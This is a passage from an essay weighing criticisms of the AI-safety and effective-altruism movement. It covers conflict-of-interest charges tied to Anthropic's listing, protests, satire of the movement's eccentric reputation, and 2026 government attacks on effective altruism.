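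A more cynical theory holds that AI companies invented the danger to advertise their products or to keep out competitors. Alexander has good evidence against this. Dario Amodei, who in 2011 had named asteroids and nuclear war as the existential risks to take seriously, was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky by October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he warned of an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. And the concern extends well beyond the companies. Yoshua Bengio, one of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, turned to campaigning in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three, put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. (Alexander counts Hinton as independent too, but he had worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. The third winner, Yann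 LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.)

Alexander's evidence shows that the fear is sincere and widely shared, but not that people with a stake in Anthropic will choose the right remedy. Sincere people can still find it easier to believe that the world needs a careful AI company than that it needs no AI companies, especially if acting on the first belief brings a lot of money to their favourite charities.

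So far, concern about AI has not prevented open opposition to Anthropic. The day before the company went public, a statement against its risk-taking was released, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. On the day of the listing, over 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company in September, two months before he would have received his shares. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) argued that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

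These people show that the argument can lead to opposition. But they are a poor test of Williams's claim, because Coxon gave up the money and several of the other leading critics belong to organisations with their own identity and funding. A better test will come when groups that evaluate AI companies start to receive large gifts from those companies' employees. Williams will have been right if the groups' reports then become less critical.

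The conflict-of-interest criticism counts heavily against the people now acting on the argument, and against strategies that need independence, such as auditing AI companies or campaigning for a halt. It doesn't make the danger smaller, so someone who accepts both the danger and the conflict of interest should give to groups that refuse industry money, or at least ones that disclose their funders.

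### What an odd reputation costs

Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, thinks the wrong sort of people are in charge. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) asks readers to imagine that the United States had ignored aviation experts and paid eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and attack people with drones. In this scenario, real drones fall on shoppers and hit airliners while the bloggers go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff and dismiss anyone who asks how the thumbs would work.

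The satire assumes that AI catastrophe is as silly as its dog scenario, which is the question at issue. Over half of the AI researchers in Grace's latest survey gave such a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and no comparable group of biologists fears the dog scenario. But part of the complaint still holds, because noticing a strange danger and writing rules that work are different skills, and people who have spent careers regulating aircraft or medicines know things about writing rules that few AI researchers do.

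In September 2026, the American government's attacks on effective altruism showed how an odd reputation can hurt a movement. Public warnings about AI had multiplied, and company leaders were calling for a slower pace. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology dangerous. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the push for regulation, and a White House memo accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families". Forlini reports that people seeking to discredit the movement also circulated some members' views on open borders and gender.

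None of this is relevant to whether anyone can control a superintelligence, which is why it was useful to officials who opposed regulation. They could attack a movement that studies the welfare of shrimp without having to answer the evidence about AI. The movement had given them material for years by following arguments wherever they led. Its reputation also hurts people outside it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel discounted Coxon's resignation largely because Coxon had earlier links to effective altruists. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) treats a long-standing fear of AI as a sign of a coordinated campaign, although Alexander cites the same kind of history as evidence of sincerity.

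The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini finds that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the attacks began, though a single poll taken afterwards can't show what people would have thought without them. Robinson says the movement is recovering from the damage FTX did and that the attention has made people curious. The attacks have probably done more harm among politicians. Concern about AI had begun to draw support from both parties, and laws will be harder to pass if the cause becomes identified with the left.

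Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) makes a more serious objection behind the mockery. It accuses effective altruists of treating a parent's special love for their own child as an evolutionary defect, because they hold that every sentient being has the same moral claim on everyone. Many effective altruists would deny that equal moral claims imply this view of parental love. Even if they did, the case for prevention would not depend on either idea. Shulman and Thornley's calculation counts only American lives, and a parent who cares only about their own children has a strong reason to want them to survive.

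Some of the damage is avoidable. Olvera says that people who think AI will probably kill everyone are a loud minority within AI safety, and suspects that some of them privately think the chance is smaller but express certainty to spur others into action. If so, they are damaging the credibility of everyone else in the field. By contrast, scientists who had themselves worked towards creating mirror life joined the public warning about mirror bacteria, so nobody could dismiss them as outsiders.

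Effective altruism's unconventional reputation is a reason not to make the movement the public face of a policy. It is a much weaker reason to stop funding work on unconventional questions, because people who care about looking normal are seldom the first to ask them.
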